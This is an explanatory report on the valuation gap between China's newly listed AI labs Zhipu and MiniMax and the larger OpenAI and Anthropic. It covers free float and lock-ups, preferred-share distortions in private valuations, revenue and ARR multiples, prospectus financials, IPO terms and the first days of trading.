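# The valuation gap between China's listed AI labs, Zhipu and MiniMax, and OpenAI and Anthropic

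## How listed and private AI companies are valued

In January 2026, the Chinese companies Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They were the first companies devoted to building large AI models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to sell shares to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies investors usually compare them with, were still private. Xu, in *MiniMax and Zhipu's stellar Hong Kong IPOs supercharge China's AI ambitions*, puts the valuations at about US$9 billion for Zhipu and US$14 billion for MiniMax, compared with roughly US$500 billion for OpenAI and US$350 billion for Anthropic.

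People use "valuation gap" to mean two things. One is the Chinese companies' total value as a percentage of the American companies' value. The other is the difference in what investors pay for each dollar of revenue. A company can have a small total value and still be expensive relative to its revenue. Both measures also depend on whether a company's value comes from a Hong Kong share price or a Silicon Valley funding round, which produce rather different kinds of figure.

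### The four companies

Zhipu is a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University. Its legal name is Knowledge Atlas Technology, and it also uses the name Z.ai. It develops the GLM family of models, which the financial data service etnet traces to a framework from 2021. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 under the stock code 2513. Linklaters (2026), a law firm that advised Zhipu on the listing, described it as the world's first initial public offering (IPO) of a large-model developer.

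MiniMax, a Shanghai company founded in 2022, listed a day later under the stock code 0100. It makes the M-series language models, the Hailuo video generator and Talkie, an app for chatting with AI characters.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are both based in San Francisco. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). In a late October newsletter, Parekh (2026) expected OpenAI to list in 2027.

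### Market capitalisation, free float and lock-ups

A listed company's value is its market capitalisation, which is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares. Zhipu sold shares at HK$116.20 each in its offering and had 440,230,190 shares afterwards, which valued it at HK$51.2 billion. Baker McKenzie (2026), the law firm that advised the underwriters, put the figure at about HK$51 billion, or US$6.55 billion.

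Converting Zhipu's and MiniMax's market values from Hong Kong dollars to US dollars adds very little error. Hong Kong's central bank, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), promises to sell Hong Kong dollars to banks at 7.75 to the US dollar and buy them back at 7.85, which keeps the market rate between the two, as HKMA's *How Does the LERS Work?* explains. Converting at 7.8 is wrong by at most about 0.6%, so HK$1 trillion is US$128 billion, give or take one billion, and any large change in either company's dollar value comes from its share price.

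The share price itself is less reliable because investors could trade very few of Zhipu's shares. A company's free float is the portion of its stock that holders are free to trade. After an IPO, lock-ups shrink the free float by barring early or large investors from selling for a period. This reassures new buyers that insiders will not dump their holdings in the first week, but it also leaves the stock very thinly traded.

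Only 11.7 million Zhipu shares, or 2.7% of the company, were free to trade after its offering, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *發售價及配發結果公告* (2026), the notice of the offer price and share allocation. They were worth about US$175 million at the offer price. Founders, staff and earlier investors held 91.5% of the company, and Chinese law barred them from selling until 7 January 2027. Cornerstone investors, large buyers who commit before an offering in return for a guaranteed allocation, held another 5.83% and had agreed not to sell until 7 July 2026. The underwriters had an option on a further 5.6 million shares, which would have raised the float to just under 4%. Zhipu warned near the top of the notice that, with so few holders owning so much of the stock, the price could swing widely even on small trades.

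The market capitalisation of HK$51 billion took the price of the 11.7 million shares that could be traded and applied it to the other 428 million. If a few thousand investors are keen to buy and nearly every existing owner is legally barred from selling, the price has to rise until some of the few shareholders who can sell agree to do so. It is hard to know what the price would have been with all the shares on sale, but there is little reason to think it would have been the same.

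A company can meet Hong Kong's minimum "public float" even when holders can sell fewer shares than that minimum. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Monthly Return for Equity Issuer and Hong Kong Depositary Receipts* (2026) certifies that Zhipu met its minimum of 10% of the listed class at the end of January. Ten per cent of that class is 21.6 million shares, nearly twice the number that holders could sell, so the public float evidently includes shares that outside investors hold under lock-up. The same return shows that more than half of Zhipu's shares, 224.5 million, were not listed. Their owners must convert them before selling them on the exchange, but the market capitalisation values each one at the price of a listed share.

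Investors also know in advance when lock-ups end. The July expiry of the cornerstone investors' lock-up would more than triple the number of tradable Zhipu shares, from 11.7 million to 37.4 million, without the company issuing any new ones. The January 2027 expiry would free another 178 million listed shares. An expiry doesn't force anyone to sell, and traders who expect selling may push the price down beforehand. Still, prices from the months before and after these expiries come from markets with very different numbers of tradable shares.

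### Post-money valuations and preferred shares

A private company has no daily share price from which to calculate its value. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed that October, there was no public market for its ordinary shares before its offering. When the press reports that such a company is "worth" US$350 billion, the figure is normally a post-money valuation. This is the price a few investors negotiated for newly issued shares, multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones and usually stock options. "Post-money" means that the total includes the cash just raised.

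The working paper *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017) is the best-known study of how well these figures reflect a company's value. It uses the payments company Square to show how the calculation works. In October 2014 Square raised US$150 million by selling 9.7 million shares at US$15.46 each. Multiplying that price by Square's 388 million total shares and options gives US$6 billion, the valuation newspapers reported. The new investors had bought 2.5% of the company, which is very close to Zhipu's free float, so in both cases the price of about one share in forty was used to value all of them.

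Private rounds have a further problem. The shares that set the price are usually better than the other shares. Venture investors mostly buy preferred shares, which give the holder a choice when the company is sold or wound up: convert into ordinary shares and take a proportionate cut, or decline and take the original investment back before ordinary shareholders get anything. If an investor puts in an amount I at a post-money valuation P, and the company later sells for X, the simplest version of the payoff is

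payoff = the larger of (I ÷ P) × X and min(I, X).

Suppose the investor pays US$100 million for a 10% stake, valuing the company at US$1 billion, and the company later sells for half that. A 10% stake in ordinary shares would fetch US$50 million, but the investor, who holds preferred shares, can decline to convert them and collect the full US$100 million. This protection makes preferred shares worth more than ordinary ones, so multiplying the preferred price by the total number of shares overvalues the ordinary shares held by employees.

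*Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) estimates the fair value of 135 US "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above US$1 billion. Gornall and Strebulaev read the contract terms in the companies' legal filings and valued each class of share with the mathematics normally used for stock options. They then solved for the company value at which the newest investors had paid a fair price for their shares and the rights attached to them. Reported valuations were on average 48% above fair value, and 14 were more than double it. Ordinary shares were 56% overvalued. At fair value, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than US$1 billion.

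The size of the overstatement depends on the terms investors get. In the working paper's baseline case, a company sells US$100 million of standard preferred shares at a US$1 billion valuation. Its fair value is US$771 million, so the headline valuation is 30% too high. The overstatement rises to 94% if the investors are promised twice their money back in a sale, and to 56% if they are guaranteed to at least break even in an IPO. Square had given its last investors an IPO guarantee of this type, worth US$18.56 a share. The model's estimate of the company's fair value was US$2.2 billion, when the headline valuation was US$6 billion. Thirteen months later Square went public at US$9 a share and had to give those investors US$93 million of extra stock. A headline valuation can also rise while the company loses value. SpaceX's rose 36% in 2008 after it promised new investors double their money,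 but Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that its fair value had fallen by 67%.

The 48% figure is not a reliable discount for OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither was a venture-backed unicorn when the sample was drawn up and the result for any one company depends on contract terms that vary widely. Larger rounds also produce less overstatement. In the model's baseline case, raising US$400 million instead of US$100 million reduces it from 30% to 14%. The model assumes that the newest investors paid a fair price for their shares, so it can't be used to judge whether they overpaid in a mania or got a bargain.

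Even the full average correction would narrow the valuation gap only slightly. If a Chinese company appears to be worth 3% of an American one, but the American valuation is 48% too high, the true figure is 4.4%. The American company is still worth more than twenty times as much. When a company lists, its preferred shares generally convert into ordinary ones, which removes this distortion.

### Revenue multiples

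The usual yardstick for a company without profits is the revenue multiple, its value divided by its revenue over the past twelve months. It adjusts for size, as the price per square metre does for houses, so it is a better guide than total value to which company investors think more highly of. The following example uses two invented companies to illustrate this.

| | Company A | Company B | A compared with B |
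|---|---|---|---|
| Value | US$3 billion | US$100 billion | 3% |
| Revenue, past twelve months | US$50 million | US$5 billion | 1% |
| Revenue multiple | 60 | 20 | 3 times |

A is worth only 3% as much as B, although investors pay US$60 for each dollar of A's yearly revenue and US$20 for each dollar of B's. The ratio of the two companies' values is always the ratio of their revenues times the ratio of their value-to-revenue multiples. A has 1% of B's revenue and three times its multiple, which gives 3% of its value. A is worth less because its revenue is so much lower, even though investors pay a steep premium for each dollar of that revenue.

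For comparison, the median US listed company traded at 1.3 times revenue in January 2011, according to *Revenue Multiples and Sector-Specific Multiples*, a chapter by Aswath Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University, in a standard valuation textbook. The average was 36, because a few companies with tiny revenues had multiples in the hundreds. Damodaran explains that analysts like revenue multiples because earnings multiples are meaningless for a company that makes losses, and because revenue is relatively hard to manipulate. But he warns that the measure can lead people to pay high prices for a fast-growing company that loses money on everything it sells.

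Whether A is overpriced depends on what happens next. If A's revenue triples in a year while B's stands still, then on next year's revenue, at today's prices, both trade at 20. Damodaran derives the multiple from the cash that shareholders will eventually receive. For a company growing at a steady rate g, whose shareholders require a return r,

value ÷ revenue = net profit margin × share of profit paid out × (1 + g) ÷ (r − g).

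A higher margin or faster growth raises the multiple, and more risk lowers it, because investors in a risky company demand a higher r. His worked example uses a two-stage version, with five years of fast growth followed by 8% growth forever. The table starts from that example and changes one input at a time.

| Case | Multiple of revenue |
|---|---|
| Growth of 20% for five years, net margin of 10%, required return of 11.5% | 2.35 |
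| Growth of 40% for the five years | 5.0 |
| Net margin of 5%, which also cuts the five-year growth rate to 10% | 0.77 |
| Required return of 13.5% | 1.4 |

Halving the margin reduces the company's value by two-thirds, because a less profitable business also has less to reinvest and so grows more slowly. Raising the required return by two percentage points, as in the last row, reduces the value by 40% even if the business doesn't change. This matters for companies that face unusual legal or political risks.

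AI labs that lose money have no net margin to put into the formula, so investors have to guess at a future one. Their best evidence is usually the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for an AI lab is largely the computing power needed to run its models. Suppose two labs both trade at 30 times revenue, one with a gross margin of 60% and the other with 20%. Investors pay US$50 for each dollar of gross profit at the first lab and US$150 at the second, three times as much for the same revenue multiple.

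Fast-growing companies prefer to quote annualised recurring revenue (ARR), also called run-rate revenue, rather than revenue from the past twelve months. ARR is the latest month's revenue projected over a year, and a company's ARR multiple is its value divided by its ARR. ARR is more up to date than the past twelve months' revenue but much less reliable. Official accounting rules don't cover it, and *Anthropic's S-1*, published by Augment, a platform for trading private shares, cautions that companies define it differently. Most annualise recent revenue, but some annualise recent bookings, which are orders that customers have placed.

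When a company is growing this fast, dividing its value by ARR gives a much lower multiple than dividing it by past revenue. Anthropic's ARR rose from US$4 billion in July 2025 to more than US$9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, which works out to about 14% a month. Even at 10% a month, a company's ARR is 60% higher than its revenue over the past twelve months, so a revenue multiple of 80 is equivalent to an ARR multiple of 50. A listed company has to publish audited revenue, while a private one can report only its ARR. Dividing Zhipu's value by its audited revenue and Anthropic's by its ARR therefore makes Anthropic look cheaper than it is.

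## What the two prospectuses showed, December 2025

Zhipu released its prospectus, which included audited accounts, on 19 December 2025, as GMT8 Press' *New stock news* (2025) reported. MiniMax released its own about 48 hours later, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*. Both issued final versions at the end of the month. Each company had around US$65 million of revenue over its latest twelve reported months, but their businesses were very different.

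### Zhipu's installed systems

Zhipu sells its models through on-premise deployment and through the cloud. On-premise deployment means building a custom system inside the customer's own data centre (Bansal, 2026, for S&P Global). Cloud customers use the models over the internet and pay by subscription or by use. Software developers send requests from their programs to the model through an API (application programming interface) and usually pay by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word.

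Zhipu's revenue grew from RMB57 million in 2022 to RMB312 million (about US$44 million) in 2024. In the first half of 2025 it was RMB191 million, more than four times that of the first half of 2024. On-premise deployment brought in 84.8% of the revenue for the first half of 2025, according to China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026), a newsletter article on both prospectuses. The buyers were state-owned enterprises, banks and government agencies that could not send their data to an outside cloud.

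On-premise deployment had a gross margin of 59.1%. The customer supplies the computers, so Zhipu doesn't pay for computing power each time someone uses the model. In the cloud business Zhipu does pay, and its margin there fell from 3.4% in 2024 to −0.4% in the first half of 2025. On-premise deployment therefore produced all of Zhipu's gross profit, which was RMB95 million for the half-year according to the *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

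The margin was good, but investors tend to pay less for this kind of project revenue. Zhipu records the revenue when a customer accepts the finished system, so it must keep winning new projects to maintain its revenue, whereas a developer who builds a product on an API pays every month. Zhipu's five largest customers supplied 40% of its revenue in the first half of 2025. China Innovation Watch reports that Zhang Peng, a co-founder, wanted the API business to reach half of revenue. At the margins of early 2025, an even split would have cut overall gross margin from 50% to 29%.

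Zhipu's home market was also small. Frost & Sullivan, which supplied the prospectus's market data, ranked Zhipu second among Chinese model developers in 2024, with 6.6% of the market. That implies a market of about RMB4.7 billion, or US$660 million, less than a tenth of the US$9 billion ARR that Anthropic reached about a year later.

### MiniMax's apps

MiniMax had no revenue in 2022, US$3.5 million in 2023 and US$30.5 million in 2024. In the first nine months of 2025 it took in US$53.4 million, nearly three times as much as in the same months of 2024. Consumer apps brought in 71% of this. Talkie and its Chinese version, Xingye, accounted for 35% of total revenue, the video generator Hailuo for 33%, and two smaller apps for the rest of the consumer share. The other 29% came from API access and services for businesses. Customers outside China supplied 73.1% of revenue, and the United States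 and Singapore were the largest foreign markets.

MiniMax's apps averaged 27.6 million monthly users in those nine months, but only 1.8 million users paid for anything. Talkie and Xingye had about 20 million monthly users and earned US$18.8 million, less than a dollar per user. Advertisers paid more than half of the total.

MiniMax's overall gross margin was 23.3%, up from 12.2% in 2024. China Innovation Watch puts the margin of the API and enterprise business at 69.4%. On revenue of US$15.4 million, that comes to US$10.7 million of the company's US$12.5 million gross profit. The consumer apps brought in 71% of the revenue but earned the remaining US$1.8 million, or 14% of the gross profit, at a margin of about 4.7%.

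MiniMax's 69.4% and Zhipu's −0.4% don't cover the same thing, so comparing them doesn't show that MiniMax ran its models far more cheaply. MiniMax's figure includes licences for customers who run its models on their own systems and pay for the computing themselves, much as Zhipu's on-premise customers do. China Innovation Watch credits MiniMax's model design for the difference, and using only part of the model for each request may well have helped.

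Selling abroad also exposed MiniMax to lawsuits in the US. On 16 September 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued it in a federal court in California over Hailuo images and videos of their characters. They accused MiniMax of infringing their copyrights and of contributing to infringement by its users. US law allows damages of up to US$150,000 per work for wilful infringement, and the studios listed about 500 copyright registrations. Damages could therefore reach about US$75 million, more than MiniMax's revenue for the nine months.

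MiniMax denied the claims, and its directors thought an award that large very unlikely, partly because many of the registrations covered the same characters. They also calculated that US$75 million was only 4.9% of the money the company would have after listing. A court order restricting Hailuo could have done more damage, since the app brought in a third of revenue. MiniMax argued, however, that the studios' characters had little to do with the app's popularity.

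### Research spending and losses

Both companies spent several times their revenue on research and development. In the table, Zhipu's research spending comes from GMT8 Press and MiniMax's comes from its prospectus.

| | Zhipu revenue (RMB million) | Zhipu research (RMB million) | Research ÷ revenue | MiniMax revenue (US$ million) | MiniMax research (US$ million) | Research ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
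| 2022 | 57.4 | 84.4 | 1.5 | 0 | 10.6 | – |
| 2023 | 124.5 | 528.9 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 70.0 | 20.2 |
| 2024 | 312.4 | 2,195.4 | 7.0 | 30.5 | 189.0 | 6.2 |
| 2025 (Zhipu six months, MiniMax nine) | 190.9 | 1,594.7 | 8.4 | 53.4 | 180.3 | 3.4 |

MiniMax's ratio of research spending to revenue fell because its revenue grew much faster, while Zhipu's ratio rose every year. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu spent RMB1.15 billion on computing power, which was 72% of its research spending and six times its revenue.

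Reported losses were even larger, at RMB2.36 billion for Zhipu in the first half of 2025 and US$512 million for MiniMax in the first nine months. These losses are the basis for China Innovation Watch's headline that both companies "burn" US$10 for every dollar of revenue. At least for MiniMax, that ratio is wrong as a measure of cash spent.

The way accountants treat preferred shares distorts both companies' reported losses. Earlier investors held preferred shares that let them demand their money back in some circumstances. Zhipu's investors could do so if the company failed to list by 2028, according to NueFunnel's blog post *The Numbers OpenAI Won't Show You*. Accounting rules treat such shares as a debt that grows as the company becomes more valuable. The company reports that growth as a loss, even though it has paid out no money.

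This effect accounted for US$313 million of MiniMax's US$512 million loss. Excluding it, staff share awards and listing costs, the company lost US$186 million. It used US$211 million in cash, or about four dollars for each dollar of revenue. The debt kept growing until the listing, when the preferred shares became ordinary ones and the debt disappeared. MiniMax's liabilities exceeded its assets by US$1.3 billion at the end of September 2025. By the end of December the gap was US$2.6 billion, according to MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

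Zhipu's headline loss also included some of this, but its research spending alone exceeded its gross profit by RMB1.5 billion in six months. That shortfall was nearly eight times its revenue, even before selling costs, so the "US$10 for every dollar" description fits Zhipu much better than MiniMax.

### How long the cash would have lasted

MiniMax was in no danger of running out of money. At the end of September 2025 it had US$1,046 million in cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit, and it expected to use US$28.1 million a month. Without the offering, it would have had

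1,046 ÷ 28.1 ≈ 37 months,

or enough to last until about October 2028. This is MiniMax's own calculation, and it assumes that spending stays flat. MiniMax's research spending had just grown 30% in a year. If total spending rose at that rate, the money would have lasted about two and a half years.

Zhipu had much less time. Its cash stood at RMB2.26 billion on 31 December 2025, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026), about a week before its shares began trading. In the first half of 2025 research cost RMB266 million a month, and gross profit covered only RMB16 million of it. At that rate Zhipu would have had

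2,260 ÷ 250 ≈ 9 months.

The estimate is rough because it leaves out sales and office costs, which would shorten the period, and bank credit and short-term investments, which would lengthen it. NueFunnel concludes from Zhipu's prospectus that the company can last three years. But RMB2.26 billion would last that long only if Zhipu spent RMB63 million a month, about a quarter of its monthly research spending, so NueFunnel must be assuming other funding or a far smaller budget.

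China Innovation Watch estimates that the offerings gave the companies enough money for 12 to 18 months at their current spending. The new money alone would last Zhipu roughly 15 months and MiniMax 21. The estimate is far too short for MiniMax's total funds, which the company had said would last 54 months even if it sold fewer shares at the lowest price in its range.

### Why they listed early

Zhipu needed money soon and MiniMax did not, so a shortage of cash can't fully explain two listings a day apart.

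One reason was that neither could expect to raise as much money privately as the American labs. Zhipu had raised just over RMB8.3 billion (about US$1.2 billion) in eight private rounds, according to the Chinese financial news service Zhitongcaijing, and by mid-2025 it had spent RMB4.4 billion on research. OpenAI was then seeking US$100 billion in a single round. American investors were also harder to reach, because since January 2025 US Treasury rules had barred them from some investments in Chinese AI companies and made them report others. Zhipu had another reason not to wait, because its investors could demand their money back if it missed the 2028 deadline.

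A price war had made it hard to earn money from APIs in China. In May 2024 DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, began selling access to its V2 model at US$0.14 per million input tokens, between a fifth and a tenth of the going rate. Within days Alibaba cut the price of its Qwen model from US$1.10 to US$0.07. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, then offered its cheapest model at US$0.04. China Innovation Watch reports that average Chinese prices had fallen 92% by January 2025.

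According to the newsletter, the price war caused the collapse of Zhipu's cloud margin and pushed both companies towards products that customers don't buy by the token. This only partly protected Zhipu, because DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters ("open weights"), so any contractor can install the models for a bank or a ministry.

China Innovation Watch also argues that both companies wanted to list before OpenAI and Anthropic, whose offerings could absorb much of the money investors had set aside for AI. This is the newsletter's inference, but it fits MiniMax better than an urgent need for money does, since the company had enough cash for three years.

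Chapter 18C of the Hong Kong exchange's rulebook, introduced in 2023, made the listings possible. The ordinary rules require profits or substantial revenue, and neither company had enough of either. Chapter 18C admits companies in fields such as AI on easier terms if their market value is high enough. It distinguishes "Commercial Companies", with at least HK$250 million of revenue in the latest audited year, from "Pre-Commercial Companies", which have less and face stricter conditions.

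Zhipu's 2024 revenue was worth about HK$340 million, and it listed as a Commercial Company. MiniMax's was worth about HK$238 million, just short of the threshold for that status, so it listed as a Pre-Commercial Company. MiniMax had to warn buyers that its risk of failure was higher, its founders faced a longer lock-up, and its stock carried a special marker. These requirements lasted until March 2026, when the exchange reclassified the company because its 2025 revenue had passed the threshold, as MiniMax's *The Stock Exchange's Approval of the Company as a Commercial Company* (2026) explains.

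### The terms of the offers

Zhipu set a fixed price, while MiniMax invited orders for 25.4 million shares at HK$151 to HK$165 each, with an option to sell 15% more. MiniMax sold 29.2 million shares at the top price, according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax Group raises $619m in Hong Kong IPO*.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Price per share | HK$116.20 | HK$165 |
| Shares sold | 37.4 million | 29.2 million |
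| Portion of the company sold | 8.5% | 9.4% |
| Sum raised | HK$4.35 billion | HK$4.82 billion |
| Cornerstone investors' purchases | HK$2.98 billion | HK$2.72 billion |
| Cornerstone investors' portion of the offer | 69% | 56% |
| Value of the whole company | HK$51.2 billion | HK$51.0 billion |

These figures leave out the extra shares that underwriters could call for after trading began. Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) gives Zhipu a slightly higher value, HK$51.8 billion, which matches the total with those shares included.

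More than half of each offer went to cornerstone investors. MiniMax had 14, including Alibaba and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, according to KrASIA's *MiniMax IPO oversubscribed 1,209 times*. Yicai Global also lists the South Korean fund manager Mirae Asset. Large American institutions could buy shares in MiniMax's offer under Rule 144A, a US exemption, according to Davis Polk's *MiniMax Group HK$4.8 billion IPO*, while Zhipu sold its shares only outside the United States.

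MiniMax's Hong Kong public offer drew HK$253 billion of margin orders, 1,209 times the roughly HK$209 million of shares initially available. That multiple, which KrASIA put in its headline, is less impressive than it sounds, because the public offer was initially only 5% of the total and people place margin orders with borrowed money, often for far more shares than they expect to get. Zhipu's public offer, also initially 5% of the total, drew orders for 1,159 times the shares available.

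Zhipu planned to spend 70% of the proceeds on research into general-purpose models. MiniMax planned to spend 70% on developing its models and another 20% on its apps and other products. MiniMax's new shareholders would have little say in this, because Yan Junjie, its founder and chief executive, held shares with ten votes each, which gave him about 72% of the votes with about 26% of the stock.

At these prices, each company was worth about US$6.5 billion, or roughly 100 times its revenue over the latest twelve reported months. Zhipu had earned about US$35 million of gross profit in its twelve months and MiniMax about US$16 million, so buyers paid about US$190 per dollar of gross profit at Zhipu and US$420 at MiniMax. Presumably they expected MiniMax's gross margin to keep rising. It had risen from 12% to 23% in under a year, while Zhipu's had fallen from 65% in 2023 to 50%.

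## The first trading days and the size of the gap in January 2026

About 420,000 people applied for shares in MiniMax's Hong Kong public offer, and they ordered 1,848 times the number available, according to Caixin Global (2026). If MiniMax had divided the initial allotment equally, each applicant would have received three shares, worth about HK$500. Bloomberg's *MiniMax Plans to Price IPO at the Top* (2026) reported that the company also planned to stop taking orders from institutions a day early. Demand for Zhipu's shares was weaker, but international investors still ordered 15.3 times the number offered to them, according to *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* (Lv, 2026).

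Order totals like these don't reliably predict how shares will trade. Public orders for Zhipu's shares covered the number available to the public 1,159 times, but the price still slipped below the offer price on the first morning.

### The two debuts

Zhipu opened on 8 January at HK$120, about 3% above its offer price of HK$116.20 (Zhou, *China's Zhipu AI debuts in Hong Kong*), then fell to HK$116.10. TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Shares Fall Below IPO Price in Hong Kong Debut* (2026) interpreted the drop as a sign of caution about Chinese AI companies.

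The shares fell only ten cents below the offer price, but they could well have fallen further without purchases by China International Capital Corporation (CICC), the investment bank responsible for stabilising the price. Knowledge Atlas Technology disclosed in February that CICC had bought 722,600 shares that day at between HK$116.10 and HK$116.20. CICC spent about HK$84 million and bought 6% of the shares that were free to trade. Hong Kong's rules allow an underwriter to support a new stock in this way for a limited period. CICC later sold the same number of shares at HK$190.70 or more, for a gain of at least HK$54 million before costs.

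Zhipu recovered to close at HK$131.50. That gave it a market capitalisation of about HK$57.9 billion, according to Wang (2026) in *AI large-model company Zhipu gains more than 13% in HK debut*.

On its first day of trading, Friday 9 January, MiniMax opened at HK$235.40, 43% above its offer price, and closed at HK$345, as RTHK reported in *MiniMax share price doubles on Hong Kong debut* (2026). Its market capitalisation at the close was HK$106.7 billion, according to *MiniMax sees market value cross HK$100b after shares jump 100% on debut* (Wang, 2026).

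| | Zhipu, 8 January | MiniMax, 9 January |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | HK$116.20 | HK$165 |
| Opening price | HK$120 | HK$235.40 |
| Prices in reports filed during the day | HK$126 to HK$131 | HK$294 |
| Closing price | HK$131.50 | HK$345 |
| Gain from offer price to close | 13.2% | 109.1% |
| Market capitalisation at the close | HK$57.9 billion | HK$106.7 billion |

Only investors who received MiniMax shares in the offer doubled their money that day. Someone who bought at the opening price made 47%. MiniMax received none of the gain because it had already sold the shares for HK$4.82 billion. They were worth HK$10.1 billion by the close.

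Trading in a small part of MiniMax's stock set its price, as with Zhipu. Cornerstone investors held 16.5 million of the shares MiniMax offered and could not sell them until July, according to National Business Daily's *跻身“万亿俱乐部”* (2026). That left 12.7 million of the offered shares, about 4% of the company, for everyone else.

Press accounts of the two days disagree, mostly because many reporters filed before the market closed. A Reuters report carried by Zawya says MiniMax was up 78% and worth US$11.6 billion, roughly its position at midday. The same report values Zhipu at US$7.4 billion, its value at Thursday's close, although the shares had risen another 15% by then. Xu's article combines MiniMax's closing value with a photo caption about a gain of 80%. eWeek's *MiniMax Stock Explodes 100% in Hong Kong AI IPO Debut* (2026) reports Zhipu's 1,159-fold oversubscription as MiniMax's. Closing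 prices also vary between accounts. Lv reports a close of HK$130.60 for Zhipu, and Zhang (2026), in *MiniMax's Stock Doubles in Value*, reports HK$335 for MiniMax. Both reporters may have taken their prices just before the exchange's closing auction, which sets the official figure.

Zhipu's shares rose faster on their second and third days of trading than on their first. They gained 20.6% on Friday, according to AFP's *Chinese AI unicorn MiniMax soars 109 percent in Hong Kong debut* (2026), and another 31.4% on Monday 12 January, which took the company's market capitalisation above HK$90 billion and left the shares about 79% above their offer price. MiniMax rose 15.4% that Monday, to more than HK$120 billion, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Startups Extend Post-Listing Rally in Hong Kong* (2026).

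### The size gap

The widely quoted values of US$9 billion for Zhipu and US$14 billion for MiniMax match their market values at the close on Friday 9 January. Zhipu, at about HK$158.60 a share, was worth HK$69.8 billion (just under US$9 billion), and MiniMax was worth HK$106.7 billion (US$13.7 billion). Dividing the rounded figures by Xu's values for the American companies gives four ratios.

| | As a percentage of OpenAI (US$500 billion) | As a percentage of Anthropic (US$350 billion) |
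|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (US$9 billion) | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| MiniMax (US$14 billion) | 2.8% | 4.0% |

OpenAI was worth about 56 times as much as Zhipu. Of the four US-Chinese pairings, Anthropic and MiniMax had the smallest gap, with Anthropic worth 25 times as much.

China Innovation Watch's article of 20 January puts the combined value of Zhipu and MiniMax at US$23 billion, which is less than 5% of OpenAI's value and 7% of Anthropic's. People often describe the gap more loosely as "less than 10% of US peers", a phrase from the bullet points at the top of the same article. The phrase is true, but it makes the gap sound much smaller than it was, because most readers will picture companies about a tenth the size of their rivals.

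The American valuations were less settled than the Hong Kong ones. Anthropic had not yet closed the funding round that valued it at US$350 billion. It was in talks to raise US$10 billion at that pre-money valuation, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Raising $10 Billion at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026), so its post-money valuation would have been US$360 billion. As recently as December 2025, its valuation had been US$183 billion (Fortune, 2026). MiniMax was worth 7.7% of that older figure and Zhipu 4.9%.

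China Innovation Watch mentions a much higher projected valuation for OpenAI, US$830 billion, if it completed a US$100 billion round. Zhipu would then have been worth 1.1% of OpenAI and MiniMax 1.7%. All of these ratios are under 10%, but "under 5%" gives a much better idea of the scale and is correct for every one except MiniMax against Anthropic's December valuation.

### Value per dollar of revenue

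Both Chinese companies were valued at higher multiples of their 2025 revenue than either American one. Investors couldn't calculate these multiples in the second week of January because none of the four companies had published its 2025 revenue, but the figures have since come out.

Zhipu's 2025 revenue was RMB724 million (about US$102 million at RMB7.1 to the dollar) and MiniMax's was US$79 million, according to National Business Daily. OpenAI's was US$13.07 billion, according to leaked audited accounts described in RTTNews' *OpenAI Revenue Surges To $13 Bln, But Losses Continue To Mount*. Anthropic's was US$4.59 billion, according to its prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic IPO招股书曝光 2025财年营收达45.9亿美元* (2026) by the Chinese financial site 金融界.

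| | Zhipu | MiniMax | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, 9 January (US$ billion) | 9 | 14 | 500 | 350 |
| 2025 revenue (US$ million) | 102 | 79 | 13,070 | 4,590 |
| Revenue multiple | 88 | 177 | 38 | 76 |
| ARR around the turn of the year (US$ million) | 146 (estimate) | 150 (February) | 21,400 | 9,000 |
| ARR multiple | 62 | 93 | 23 | 39 |

MiniMax was by far the most expensive of the four companies relative to revenue. Investors valued it at 177 times its 2025 revenue, more than twice Anthropic's multiple and more than four times OpenAI's. Its lower revenue therefore accounts for the entire gap in value between it and the two US companies. MiniMax had 0.6% of OpenAI's revenue and 4.6 times its multiple, so it was worth 2.8% as much. At OpenAI's multiple, it would have been worth US$3 billion.

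Growth in 2025 also doesn't explain why buyers in Hong Kong were paying more per dollar of revenue for Zhipu and MiniMax. Zhipu's revenue rose 132% and MiniMax's 159%, but OpenAI's rose about 250% and Anthropic's 1,088%, from much larger starting points.

The Chinese labs were also more expensive as a multiple of ARR, though these figures are rougher. OpenAI's ARR was US$21.4 billion at the end of 2025, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualised revenue*. That is a little less than its accounts suggest, since monthly revenue of nearly US$2 billion comes to almost US$24 billion a year. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, OpenAI's annualised figures leave out licensing income from Microsoft and large one-time deals, which may explain most of the difference. Anthropic's ARR had passed US$9 billion by January. National Business Daily puts MiniMax's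 ARR at more than US$150 million, but that figure is from February, so its January multiple was probably somewhat higher than 93.

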